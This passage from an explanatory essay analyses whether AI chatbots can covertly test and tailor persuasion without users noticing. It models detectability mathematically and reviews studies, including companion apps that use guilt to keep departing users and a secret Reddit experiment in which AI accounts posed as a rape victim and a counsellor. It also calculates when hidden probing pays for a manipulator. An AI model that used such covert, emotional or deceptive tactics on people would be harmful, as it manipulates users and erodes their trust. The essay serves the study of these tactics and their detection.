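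Varying the wording has a different possible drawback, because some of the variants will be poor. Mayer and colleagues measured this with text messages encouraging people to eat fewer unhealthy snacks. They first used a questionnaire to estimate which of four strategies, including authority and scarcity, would suit each person best. Participants kept a food diary for a week, then got one message a day for another week. Some got the strategy that suited them best, some the one that suited them least, and some a random mixture.

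The random mixture did about as well as the well-suited messages, and both did better than the badly suited ones. So a persuader that experimented at random would have done almost as well as one that already knew which messages suited each person. But the analysis included only 55 people, too few to rule out a moderate difference, and Kaptein and others had earlier concluded from the same data that well-suited messages beat the random mixture.

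### A model of what each side can learn

If experimenting reduces persuasion only slightly, the remaining question is whether the target can detect it. The model below is illustrative and uses invented numbers, so it is not a research finding. It compares how much a persuader learns from varying its messages with how much evidence of the experiment the variation gives the target.

Suppose Dana regularly asks the chatbot about travel, and it tests whether she responds better to warmer wording. If each answer is scored for warmth, the scores will vary even without a test, because her questions differ. Let σ² be the variance of this ordinary variation. To run the test, the chatbot also makes each answer warmer or cooler by a random amount. These added changes have variance δ², so their typical size is δ.

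To learn from this, the chatbot checks whether Dana responded better when it had added warmth than when it had taken some away. Larger changes make her preference easier to detect among the other influences on her response, and more messages help chance influences cancel out. Over *n* messages, the precision of its estimate grows in proportion to *n*δ². Sixteen messages with δ = 1 and 256 messages with δ = 0.25 both give *n*δ² = 16, so the chatbot learns the same amount from either. It can't rely on the ordinary variation in its warmth instead, because that depends on the situation. If it is always warmer when Dana sounds upset, her response may be due to her mood rather than the warmth.

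Dana doesn't know which answers had warmth added. The additions average out to zero, so the answers are no warmer overall. She could notice only that they vary more than they otherwise would, with a variance of σ² + δ² instead of σ². The strength of her evidence is the ratio of how probable the answers are if the chatbot is testing her to how probable they are if it isn't. Statisticians often use the natural logarithm of this ratio, measured in nats, because evidence from separate messages can then be added up. Zero nats is no evidence either way, one nat is a ratio of about 2.7, and two nats is about 7.4.

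If both kinds of variation follow a bell curve and the chatbot really is testing, *n* messages give Dana on average

(*n*/2) × [δ²/σ² − ln(1 + δ²/σ²)]

nats of evidence. When δ is much smaller than σ, this is close to *n*δ⁴/(4σ⁴). The fourth power matters most. If the chatbot halves δ, it learns a quarter as much from each message and needs four times as many. But each message now gives Dana only about a sixteenth as much evidence, so even after four times as many messages she has about a quarter of the evidence she would have had.

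The table sets σ to 1. The last column assumes that Dana initially thought there was a 10 per cent chance that the chatbot was testing her.

| Messages | Size of the changes (δ) | Average evidence | Ratio | Dana's estimate afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1 | 2.5 nats | 12 | 56% |
| 64 | 0.5 | 0.86 nats | 2.4 | 21% |
| 256 | 0.25 | 0.24 nats | 1.3 | 12% |

The chatbot learns the same amount in every row. In the top row Dana has good reason to be suspicious, but in the bottom row she has almost none, although she has read 16 times as many messages. (The shorter formula gives 0.25 nats for the bottom row, which is nearly right, but 4 nats for the top row, where δ is too large for it.)

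This imbalance exists because the chatbot has a record of what it added and Dana doesn't. If she had a list of the additions, she could check whether the answers followed it. Her evidence would be *n*δ²/(2σ²), or 8 nats in every row, which is a likelihood ratio of about 3,000. So an auditor who can read a persuader's records could easily detect tests that the target has almost no chance of noticing.

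The model overestimates Dana by assuming that she remembers every answer, can judge its warmth exactly and knows how much an honest chatbot's answers vary. But she reads words rather than scores, so a single oddly affectionate reply about bus times could make her more suspicious than the formula implies.

### What limits slow testing

A persuader can keep its variations small and still learn enough only if it sends many messages, and many persuaders can't send 256. At one message every three days, that would take just over two years. With only 16 messages at δ = 0.25, the margin of error on the chatbot's estimate would be four times as wide as with 256. This limit restrains a campaign that contacts voters a few times before an election much more than an assistant that somebody consults all day, which at five messages a day would send 256 in less than two months.

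People also change. If Dana moves to the day shift or grows tired of the chatbot's tone, her old responses no longer predict her new ones well. Suppose only the last 50 messages are still informative. To keep *n*δ² at 16, the chatbot needs a δ of about 0.57, and those 50 messages give Dana about 1.1 nats of evidence. The chatbot also has to keep testing to keep its estimate up to date, so her evidence keeps growing. After 200 messages she has just over 4 nats, a ratio of about 70, while the chatbot's estimate is no more accurate than it was after 50. Her evidence accumulates only if she keeps the old messages. If she forgets them, she loses it as quickly as the chatbot's data go out of date.

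Often the persuader can't see the response it is trying to influence. The chatbot can read Dana's reply, but it can't see how she votes, and her reply may be friendly only because she wants to end the conversation. If it can observe only one response in four, it needs four times as many messages to learn the same amount, and Dana sees all of them. With δ = 0.25, that means 1,024 messages and nearly 1 nat of evidence.

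The model also leaves out one-off requests, such as the swindler's request for Dana's savings. Her taste for warm travel advice may not carry over to that request, and she will not mistake it for an ordinary variation in travel advice, however gently he words it. Long, patient testing therefore works best for outcomes the persuader can seek repeatedly, such as purchases, clicks and small shifts of opinion.

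### People who compare notes

So far Dana has had only her own messages as evidence, but she could pool them with other people's. If ten people each receive 256 small variations, each has 0.24 nats of evidence and together they have 2.4, about as much as one person who received 16 large variations. Pooling helps less if the persuader wants to know only what works on average. It can then spread the 256 messages across all ten people, and their combined records contain no more evidence than Dana's would if she had received all 256 herself.

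People gain much more if they compare answers to the same request made at the same moment. This removes the differences between requests, which cause most of the ordinary variation. If σ falls from 1 to 0.25, each small variation gives about 160 times as much evidence.

An American investigation into grocery prices used this method. Instacart, a delivery company, let retailers show different shoppers different prices for the same item, and Fortune (2025) reports that this was meant to help the retailers learn what customers would pay. The prices were therefore probes, although they weren't messages. Groundwork Collaborative, an advocacy group, worked with Consumer Reports and More Perfect Union to have 437 volunteers add the same items from the same shop to their baskets at the same time (*Same Cart Different Price*, 2025). The groups found more than one price for 74 per cent of the items.

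Gardner and Gedye (2026), who presented the investigation to a United Nations working group on consumer protection, describe the remaining steps, in which the volunteers took screenshots and the researchers compared them. None of this required special access or clever statistics. But BGR's *Instacart Ends AI Price Experiment After Consumer Reports Investigation* points out that an ordinary shopper could not have discovered the tests alone. Someone who sees one price for a box of cereal has nothing to compare it with. All the volunteers had been part of the experiments without knowing it, and some products had as many as five prices.

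Instacart said it was running A/B tests, in which a company shows alternatives to different groups and compares the results, and that reports had confused these with prices that follow demand or depend on a shopper's personal data. If that is accurate, retailers learned from the tests about shoppers in general, not individuals. The distinction matters for fairness, but it did not affect how visible the tests were.

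Prices are unusually easy to compare, because two people who buy the same cereal from the same shop at the same minute expect to pay the same. But chatbots word their answers differently from one conversation to the next even when nobody is running a test. If Dana and her neighbour find that the chatbot gave them different arguments for the congestion charge, they can attribute the difference to having asked different questions. Detecting a test in conversation would therefore require someone to organise many volunteers to ask identical questions.

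### When using the knowledge gives it away

A manipulator can collect information about Dana without attracting attention, but it gains nothing until it acts on that information, and then she may notice. Kim and colleagues recall that Target, an American retailer, analysed a teenager's purchases and sent her pregnancy-related coupons. She was pregnant, and her family hadn't known. Nobody had objected while the company was recording what she bought.

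White and colleagues (2008) studied a milder form of the problem. They showed students marketing emails containing varying amounts of personal information, from a name and home town to tastes in reading or cooking, according to the University of Illinois News Bureau's *Personal information in e-mail marketing can backfire, study indicates*. Very personal emails put students off when the offer was of little use to them and the firm hadn't explained how the details related to it. When the offer was valuable and the connection clear, the amount of personal information made no difference. The students had supplied the information themselves, so they were reacting to its use rather than its collection.

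White described the result as a boomerang, although the research only compared more personal emails with less personal ones.

Kim and colleagues tested whether people care where the information used to target advertisements comes from. They first asked 149 people to rate 30 ways companies choose advertisements. People objected more to companies using information from other websites than from the site they were on, and more to guesses about them than to facts they had stated. In two experiments, participants then saw an advertisement with or without a sentence explaining why they were seeing it, and rated their interest in the company from 1 to 7.

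| Explanation | Interest in a bookshop | Interest in an art gallery |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.87 | 2.96 |
| An acceptable source (clicks on the same site, or facts people had stated) | 3.56 | 3.10 |
| An unacceptable source (clicks on another site, or guesses about them) | 2.83 | 2.52 |

The unacceptable sources reduced interest, while the acceptable ones had no reliable effect. But on the websites of two loyalty schemes, where Kim and colleagues expected customers to trust the company, revealing an acceptable source increased clicks on recommended products. The click rate rose from about 9 per cent to 10 per cent on one site and from 8 per cent to 12 per cent on the other.

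These results are a problem for a manipulator that relies on quiet probes. Watching people and varying the wording are hard to notice, but they produce guesses, which are what people most dislike discovering. If the chatbot had inferred from the times of Dana's messages that she works nights, mentioning it might have alarmed her. She had no reason to mind because it asked and she told it. The problem arises only if people learn where the information came from, though. Kim and colleagues placed the explanation right beside the advertisement, which companies rarely do, and an occasional "why am I seeing this?" link protects only those who click on it.

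People don't always resist a message when they notice that it is personal. In *Annie, Are You Okay?*, Rahman, Cowan and Desai (2026) asked 240 Americans with experience of the stock market to rank three pharmaceutical companies as investments. Each participant then discussed the ranking with GPT-5.4, which argued for an order assigned in advance, and ranked the companies again. The researchers varied two kinds of personalisation independently. In style-based personalisation, the AI matched its manner to the participant's personality, for example by using exclamation marks with extraverts. In context-based personalisation, it tied its arguments to the participant's circumstances, such as their job, income or household. The facts about the companies stayed the same.

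| | Without | With |
|---|---|---|
| Style: how far people noticed it (1–7) | 4.72 | 5.23 |
| Style: changed their ranking | 40.8% | 53.3% |
| Context: how far people noticed it (1–7) | 3.39 | 5.57 |
| Context: changed their ranking | 35.0% | 59.2% |

Context-based personalisation was much easier to notice, yet it had the clearer effect. It also moved people's rankings closer to the one the AI was arguing for. Style had a smaller effect, which was no longer significant after the researchers corrected for the number of outcomes tested. People who got context-based personalisation said they felt more influenced, but they did not rate the AI as less trustworthy or say they were less willing to use it again. They liked the AI slightly less, though that difference could be due to chance.

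Participants knew that the AI favoured a ranking and was using their details, but not that the researchers had chosen the ranking beforehand, so the result doesn't show that people ignore manipulation once they detect it. The effect was also limited. Context-based personalisation changed how people ordered the companies but not how much their stated willingness to invest shifted towards the AI's favourite, and nobody had money at stake.

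Participants in Rahman and colleagues' study had just supplied their details in a questionnaire, and the AI connected each detail to an argument. The students in White's study had also supplied their details, but they resented emails that used them for no clear purpose. People seem to accept visible personalisation when they know where the information came from and can see why it is relevant. Dana's chatbot met both conditions when it told her about the exemption for night journeys.

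## What happens after a test is noticed

Suppose Dana works out why the chatbot asked whether she had children. She will probably discount the argument that the question was meant to set up, and experiments with warnings suggest that this would roughly halve the argument's effect. But she may also distrust what the chatbot tells her next week, stop using it, give it misleading answers, or warn her neighbours. Losing half the effect of one message rarely deters a manipulator, so people's protection depends largely on these later reactions.

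### Companion apps and the user who says goodbye

Companion apps such as Replika and Character.ai offer an AI friend or partner to chat with, and their owners generally earn more the longer people stay. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) tested how six of these apps respond when a user says goodbye. They used a language model to write the user's side of 1,200 short conversations, each ending with a farewell. Across five of the apps, 37 per cent of the replies used guilt, neediness or another emotional tactic to keep the user there, ranging from 13.5 per cent on Chai to 59 per cent on PolyBuzz. The sixth app, Flourish, which focuses on mental health, produced no such replies.

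De Freitas and colleagues then tested how people respond to the tactics. In one experiment, 1,161 people chatted with an AI companion for 15 minutes, sent a farewell, and received either a plain goodbye or one of five manipulative replies taken from the apps. They could then leave at once or keep chatting for up to ten minutes. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read one of the replies, imagined that an app had sent it, and rated on a 100-point scale how likely they were to quit the app and to criticise it to others.

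| Reply to the goodbye | Time spent afterwards | Messages sent | Intention to quit | Intention to criticise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain goodbye | 16 seconds | 0.2 | 46 | 35 |
| Teaser: it wants to say one more thing | 98 seconds | 3.6 | 43 | 36 |
| Surprise that the user is leaving already | 43 seconds | 1.0 | 48 | 39 |
| Complaint that the user hasn't answered | 55 seconds | 1.5 | 60 | 52 |
| Plea that it exists only for the user | 42 seconds | 0.9 | 70 | 62 |
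| Pretending to grab the user's arm | 63 seconds | 1.6 | 74 | 67 |

All five manipulative replies kept people longer than the plain goodbye did, but not because people enjoyed them. Curiosity helped explain the teaser's effect. Anger helped explain why people sent more messages, but not why they stayed longer, which suggests that angry people typed a quick protest and left. De Freitas and colleagues read 250 conversations that continued after a manipulative reply, and in three quarters of them the person repeated that they were leaving. When the chatbot pretended to grab people by the arm, a third objected, and one asked, "Are you threatening me?" A company that judged its tactics by counting messages would have recorded these protests as engagement, so a manipulator that learns by trial and error can mistake reactance for success.

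The results for the teaser weaken the protective argument most. People who read it rated it as more manipulative than a plain goodbye but were no more inclined to quit or complain, so they apparently noticed the tactic without minding it much. The teaser also held people longest, and in a further experiment with 1,160 people it worked as well after a five-minute chat as after a 15-minute one. A company that tried all five replies would probably settle on the teaser, partly because users resented the other four.

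The teaser may do more harm than the ratings suggest, because the plain goodbye in the second experiment was curt ("Okay. That's all for now"). A friendlier one might have made people less inclined to quit, and the teaser would then have looked worse by comparison. No one tracked real users to see who left, either. The ratings only measure what people said they would do with an imaginary app, which often differs from what people actually do.

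There is some direct evidence that people tell others what they noticed. One participant in the chat experiment posted a screenshot of the farewell on Reddit and started a thread of 25 comments. Several people called the chatbot clingy or possessive, and another participant recognised the study. Nobody organised this discussion, but it took place in a forum for people who take part in paid studies, where discussing them is normal. Someone who has confided in an AI partner for months may be less willing to post the conversation.

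### A secret experiment on Reddit

On the Reddit forum r/changemyview, people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. Willison's *Unauthorized Experiment on CMV Involving AI-generated Comments* reports that University of Zurich researchers secretly posted AI-written comments there for four months, from November 2024 to March 2025. The Decoder counts 1,783 comments, which earned 137 "deltas", the symbol users award to a comment that changed their view. That is about one for every 13 comments.

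The forum's moderators learned of the experiment only when the researchers told them. In *Reddit slams 'unethical experiment' that deployed secret AI bots in forum*, Ho (2025) reports that the moderators then alerted the forum's 3.8 million users. They did so in late April 2025, after the experiment had ended. Some users may have suspected individual comments, but their suspicions evidently did not expose the experiment.

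Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) describes the reaction after the disclosure, including some 1,500 comments on the moderators' announcement and a formal warning to the principal investigator. The university at first declined to block publication because it considered the risks minimal and the insights important. Reddit's chief lawyer then said the company was considering legal action, as 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* reports, and the university announced that the results would not be published. The researchers lost their publication because the experiment was exposed, but a manipulator would not have announced the experiment and might have lost nothing.

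The experiment may also have harmed people who had nothing to do with it. Sara Gilbert, a Cornell University researcher quoted by Retraction Watch, asked whether people would still trust that they weren't talking to bots, and whether the forum could serve its purpose if they didn't. One reader commented that if AI posts became common, they would no longer let anything they read online change their mind. These are predictions, and nobody seems to have measured whether the forum's members became harder to persuade. If they did, honest members lost influence too. A manipulator bears only a small part of that loss, so it has less reason to avoid causing it.

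The anger had several possible causes. The AI accounts had claimed to be a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, and they broke the forum's rules. The moderators also objected to the experimenting itself, saying that people do not come to the forum "to be experimented upon" (Engadget, *Researchers secretly experimented on Reddit users with AI-generated comments*, 2025).

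### Whether people object to the experiment itself

If people resent experiments as such, a manipulator that tests two harmless messages risks more anger than one that just uses either of them. *Objecting to experiments that compare two unobjectionable policies or treatments* (Meyer, Heck and colleagues, 2019) reports 16 studies of this kind of resentment, with 5,873 people. In one, participants read about a hospital director who wanted to remind doctors of safety precautions. For some participants, the director had the precautions printed on every doctor's badge. For others, the director put up posters, and for a third group, the director randomly assigned patients to one method or the other to see which worked better. On a scale from 1 (very inappropriate) to 5 (very appropriate), the average rating was 3.9 for the badges, 4.4 for the posters and 2.7 for the experiment.

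Part of the objection concerned consent. Across four of the studies, 18 per cent of people who read about an experiment complained that nobody had asked or told those affected. Fewer than 1 per cent made this complaint about a policy imposed on everyone, although nobody had asked the people it affected either.

Dietvorst, Mislavsky and Simonsohn (2019), in *Experimentation Aversion*, argue that people object to an experiment because they dislike something in it, not because they dislike experimenting. If 30 per cent of diners can't eat dairy and another 30 per cent can't eat peanuts, 60 per cent will object to a random choice between a dairy dessert and a peanut one, though none of them minds randomness. The figures in one of the original studies fit this explanation. About 19 per cent of people objected to each of two retirement policies, and 37 per cent objected to testing one against the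 other. If few people disliked both policies, 37 per cent is roughly the share who disliked at least one. Dietvorst and colleagues reanalysed seven scenarios this way and found no remaining aversion to experiments. They also think the hospital story is misleading, because only the version with the experiment reveals that the director is withholding a second way to save lives.

In *Objecting to experiments even while approving of the policies or treatments they compare*, Heck, Chabris and colleagues (2020) had 1,955 people rate both policies and the experiment comparing them. In four of five scenarios, the experiment scored lower on average than the policy each person liked less, which the dessert argument cannot explain. But while 37 per cent of people rated the experiment below both policies, 37 per cent ranked it as the best of the three options. These figures come from different measures,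 so the two groups may overlap.

The effect also seems to depend on details. Mazar and colleagues reproduced the original result but did not find it consistently in six modified versions. Bas, Vosgerau and Ciulli (2023) reply in *No evidence that experiment aversion is not a robust empirical phenomenon* that the modified versions changed too many things at once to show why.

A sizeable minority seems to dislike some experiments for their own sake. But all of these participants were judging invented decisions that affected other people, so the studies only hint at how Dana would feel if she found that a chatbot had been testing her. They do suggest that a manipulator can avoid much of the anger by testing only variants that people would accept individually. Testing two polite descriptions of a bus timetable would presumably offend far fewer people than testing a false claim to have survived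 rape.

### Staying, but giving misleading answers

Someone who knows that a system is learning from her can also use that learning to her advantage. Economists have studied this in cases where sellers set prices based on a buyer's past decisions. Suppose a taxi app offers Dana a ride home each day for 100 days, and each ride is worth £10 to her. The app starts at £8. It keeps that price if she accepts, but permanently drops it to £4 if she refuses ten days in a row.

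If Dana accepts any price below £10, she gains £2 a day, or £200 in total, and the app takes £800. If she refuses for ten days and then accepts, she gains £6 on each of the remaining 90 days, or £540, and the app takes only £360. Her refusals have misled the app into treating £8 as more than she would pay. But if she is impatient, so that each day's ride matters to her less than about 90 per cent as much as the previous day's, she does better to accept £8 from the start.

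In *Learning Prices for Repeated Auctions with Strategic Buyers*, Amin, Rostamizadeh and Syed (2013) prove that no learning method can remove the problem. In their model, prices and the buyer's valuations lie between 0 and 1. For every learning method, there is some buyer from whom the seller earns at least *H*/12 less than it would by charging an honest buyer the best fixed price, where *H* is the sum of the weights that the buyer gives to each round.

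A perfectly patient buyer gives every round a weight of 1, so over 1,200 rounds *H* is 1,200 and the loss is at least 100. Over twice as many rounds, the loss is at least 200, so the seller never learns enough to stop losing. If each round counts for only 90 per cent as much as the one before, *H* stays below 10 and the minimum loss stays below 1, however many rounds there are. Amin and colleagues give learning methods that work against such impatient buyers.

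Any rule that lowers a seller's price after refusals gives the buyer a reason to refuse worthwhile purchases. If the seller sets prices at random and ignores the answers, the buyer has no reason to lie, but the seller can't use what it learns. Testing for longer before acting on the results can discourage lying, because the buyer then has to give up more worthwhile purchases to keep up the pretence. So a manipulator that suspects strategic answers may have to run more tests, and each gives the target another chance to notice.

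Dana could use the same method on the campaign's chatbot. If it drops the pressure and looks for a concession whenever she complains, she should complain early, even about arguments she finds fairly convincing. But the theorem assumes that the seller announces its method, and that the buyer knows what she wants and works out the best response. Dana would have to know that the chatbot was testing her and roughly how it reacted to refusals. If it made only small changes of wording, she would have little chance of learning either.

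The best evidence of such behaviour comes from professional buyers. Amin and colleagues cite a study that found strategic bidding in auctions for search advertisements, and *Learning in repeated auctions* (Nedelec, Calauzènes and Perchet, 2020) reviews ways buyers can manipulate a seller that learns. Advertisers may use software to bid thousands of times a day. Kirmani and Campbell found that ordinary shoppers can play along with a salesperson for their own ends, but that is much simpler than calculating the best sequence of refusals.

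Even a perfectly strategic target can protect only information about herself. If the taxi app sets Dana's price from what earlier passengers paid, her refusals affect only later passengers, so she gains nothing by lying. The same applies to a chatbot that learns which tactics work on the public and uses them on each person once.

### Winning back someone who resists

Therapists often have to persuade people who resent persuasion. In *Enhancing motivation for change in problem drinking*, Miller, Benefield and Tonigan (1993) offered 42 problem drinkers two sessions about their drinking, randomly assigning each to a counsellor who confronted them, a counsellor who mainly listened, or a waiting list. Clients resisted the confrontational style significantly more than the listening style, and those who resisted more had worse outcomes a year later. But the two styles did not differ in their overall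 effect on drinking.

The more a therapist confronted a client, the more the client was drinking a year later (*r* = 0.65). The correlation is very strong, but the group was small, and it does not show that confrontation caused the drinking, because therapists may have confronted the clients who drank most or were least willing to change. The random comparison is better evidence. It shows that pressure provoked resistance, but not that it made the treatment fail.

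The listening style was motivational interviewing, in which the therapist draws out the client's own reasons to change instead of supplying them. Miller and Rose, in *Toward a Theory of Motivational Interviewing* (2009), report that clients in the 1993 trial voiced about twice as many arguments for change with this style and half as much resistance. This kind of resistance also appears and subsides quickly. Miller and Rose describe research by Patterson and Forgatch in which, within a single session, the same clients resisted more when the therapist became directive and less when the therapist went back to listening.

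That makes it useful to the persuader. NREPP's *Motivational Interviewing* describes resistance as a signal for the therapist to adjust the approach. Dana's chatbot did this when it apologised for the guilt trip and asked what worried her. Research by the psychologist Larry Beutler and colleagues also supports being less directive with clients who are high in reactance. Both therapists and manipulators can learn from early objections how directive to be later.

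Agreement seems to be a less reliable signal than resistance. In the 1993 trial, clients' resistance predicted how much they drank, but the number of arguments they made for change did not. Later work found that the strength of clients' commitment to change was a better predictor, especially towards the end of a session. So a manipulator may learn more from Dana's complaint than from a polite remark that the plan sounds fair.

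Motivational interviewing doesn't always work. Miller and Rose count more than 200 trials, with good results for many problems but also several failures, and even the same treatment has worked at some clinics and not at others. It also repairs a particular kind of damage, since the clients knew what their therapists wanted and resented being pushed. A gentler tone, or a reminder that someone is free to refuse, can reduce that resentment. These help less when someone has discovered a hidden aim, so Dana might forgive a clumsy guilt trip sooner than a secret experiment. Some customers of the bookselling chatbot, for example, gave up their books after learning of its bias.

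### Scammers who gain from being obvious

Some manipulators want most people to see through them. In one online catalogue of scam emails, 51 per cent mentioned Nigeria and another 34 per cent mentioned other West African countries, even though so many people recognise the story as a fraud. In *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?*, Herley (2012) argues that an absurd story helps the scammer by discouraging replies from people who would later grow suspicious and drop out. Sending an email costs almost nothing, but following up each reply takes hours, so the scammer loses money on these people.

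An invented example shows how this pays. Suppose each follow-up costs $20 in time, and each victim brings in $2,000 after costs.

| Email | Replies | Victims | Gain from victims | Wasted on the others | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Believable | 1,000 | 5 | $10,000 | $19,900 | −$9,900 |
| Absurd | 20 | 4 | $8,000 | $320 | $7,680 |

With the absurd email, the sender loses one victim but saves the cost of almost a thousand fruitless conversations. In general, if each victim brings in *G* and each failed conversation costs *C*, following up everyone who replies is profitable only if the share of victims among them exceeds *C*/(*G* + *C*). In this example, that threshold is about 1 per cent.

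Early detection therefore protects the people who notice the scam while making it more efficient against those who don't. Someone who recognises the scam but pretends to be interested harms the scammer more than someone who deletes the email, because the scammer wastes time on them. Herley's model explains why scammers would send absurd emails, but Herley does not test whether they reason this way. The model also assumes that follow-up is expensive. If an AI could conduct each conversation for ten cents, the believable email would make about $9,900 and the absurd one about $8,000. Scammers would then lose this reason to be obvious, and scams might become harder to recognise.

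### Adding up the costs

Suppose a chatbot's default approach wins Dana's support 40 per cent of the time, while an approach it has fitted to her through ten probes wins it 50 per cent of the time. If she notices any of the probes, the chance of success falls by 48 per cent. That figure comes from Orchinik and Rand's estimate of how much a warning reduced changes in people's views, and the others are invented.

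If Dana notices each probe with probability *q*, independently of the others, the chance that she notices at least one is *D* = 1 − (1 − *q*)¹⁰. The chance of success after probing is 0.5 × (1 − 0.48*D*). If she leaves for good as soon as she notices a probe, that chance falls to 0.5 × (1 − *D*).

| Chance of noticing each probe | Chance of noticing at least one | Success if she stays | Success if she leaves |
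|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 18% | 46% | 41% |
| 5% | 40% | 40% | 30% |
| 10% | 65% | 34% | 17% |

Without probing, the chatbot succeeds 40 per cent of the time. If Dana stays after noticing a probe, probing is worthwhile as long as she notices each one less than about 5 per cent of the time. If she leaves, the limit is about 2 per cent. Her freedom to leave therefore more than halves the limit. Warning others has a similar effect. If Dana stays but warns off one neighbour, whom the default approach would have persuaded 40 per cent of the time, the limit falls to 1.7 per cent.

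The manipulator can also make fewer probes. If five were enough to find the better approach, it could tolerate about a 10 per cent chance of detection per probe when Dana stays and 4 per cent when she leaves. An apology that restores some of her goodwill would raise these limits further, because each detection would do the manipulator less harm.

The assumption of independence matters even more. If four people in five never notice a probe and the fifth notices half of them, people still notice 10 per cent of probes on average, but only 20 per cent of people ever become suspicious, compared with 65 per cent in the table. Success after probing is then 45 per cent if those who notice stay and 40 per cent if they leave. So at the same average rate of noticing, probing that would otherwise be a clear mistake can be roughly harmless to the manipulator if a few alert people do most of the noticing.

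Detection rates for probes are unknown. The nearest figure is perhaps the 14.6 per cent of Salvi and colleagues' shoppers who reported bias after a whole conversation with the chatbot that hid its intent. If ten probes together had that chance of being noticed, the chatbot would succeed 46 per cent of the time if people who noticed stayed and 43 per cent if they left, and probing would be worthwhile in both cases.

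These sums also treat Dana as the only target. Suppose the chatbot tries its ten probes on each of 100 other people. Each person has a 10 per cent chance of noticing each probe, and leaves if they do. The chatbot wins over about 17 of them, instead of the 40 it would have won with the default approach. But if what it learns works equally well on everyone else, it gains ten extra successes for every 100 people it talks to afterwards, without probing them, and makes up the loss after about 230 people.
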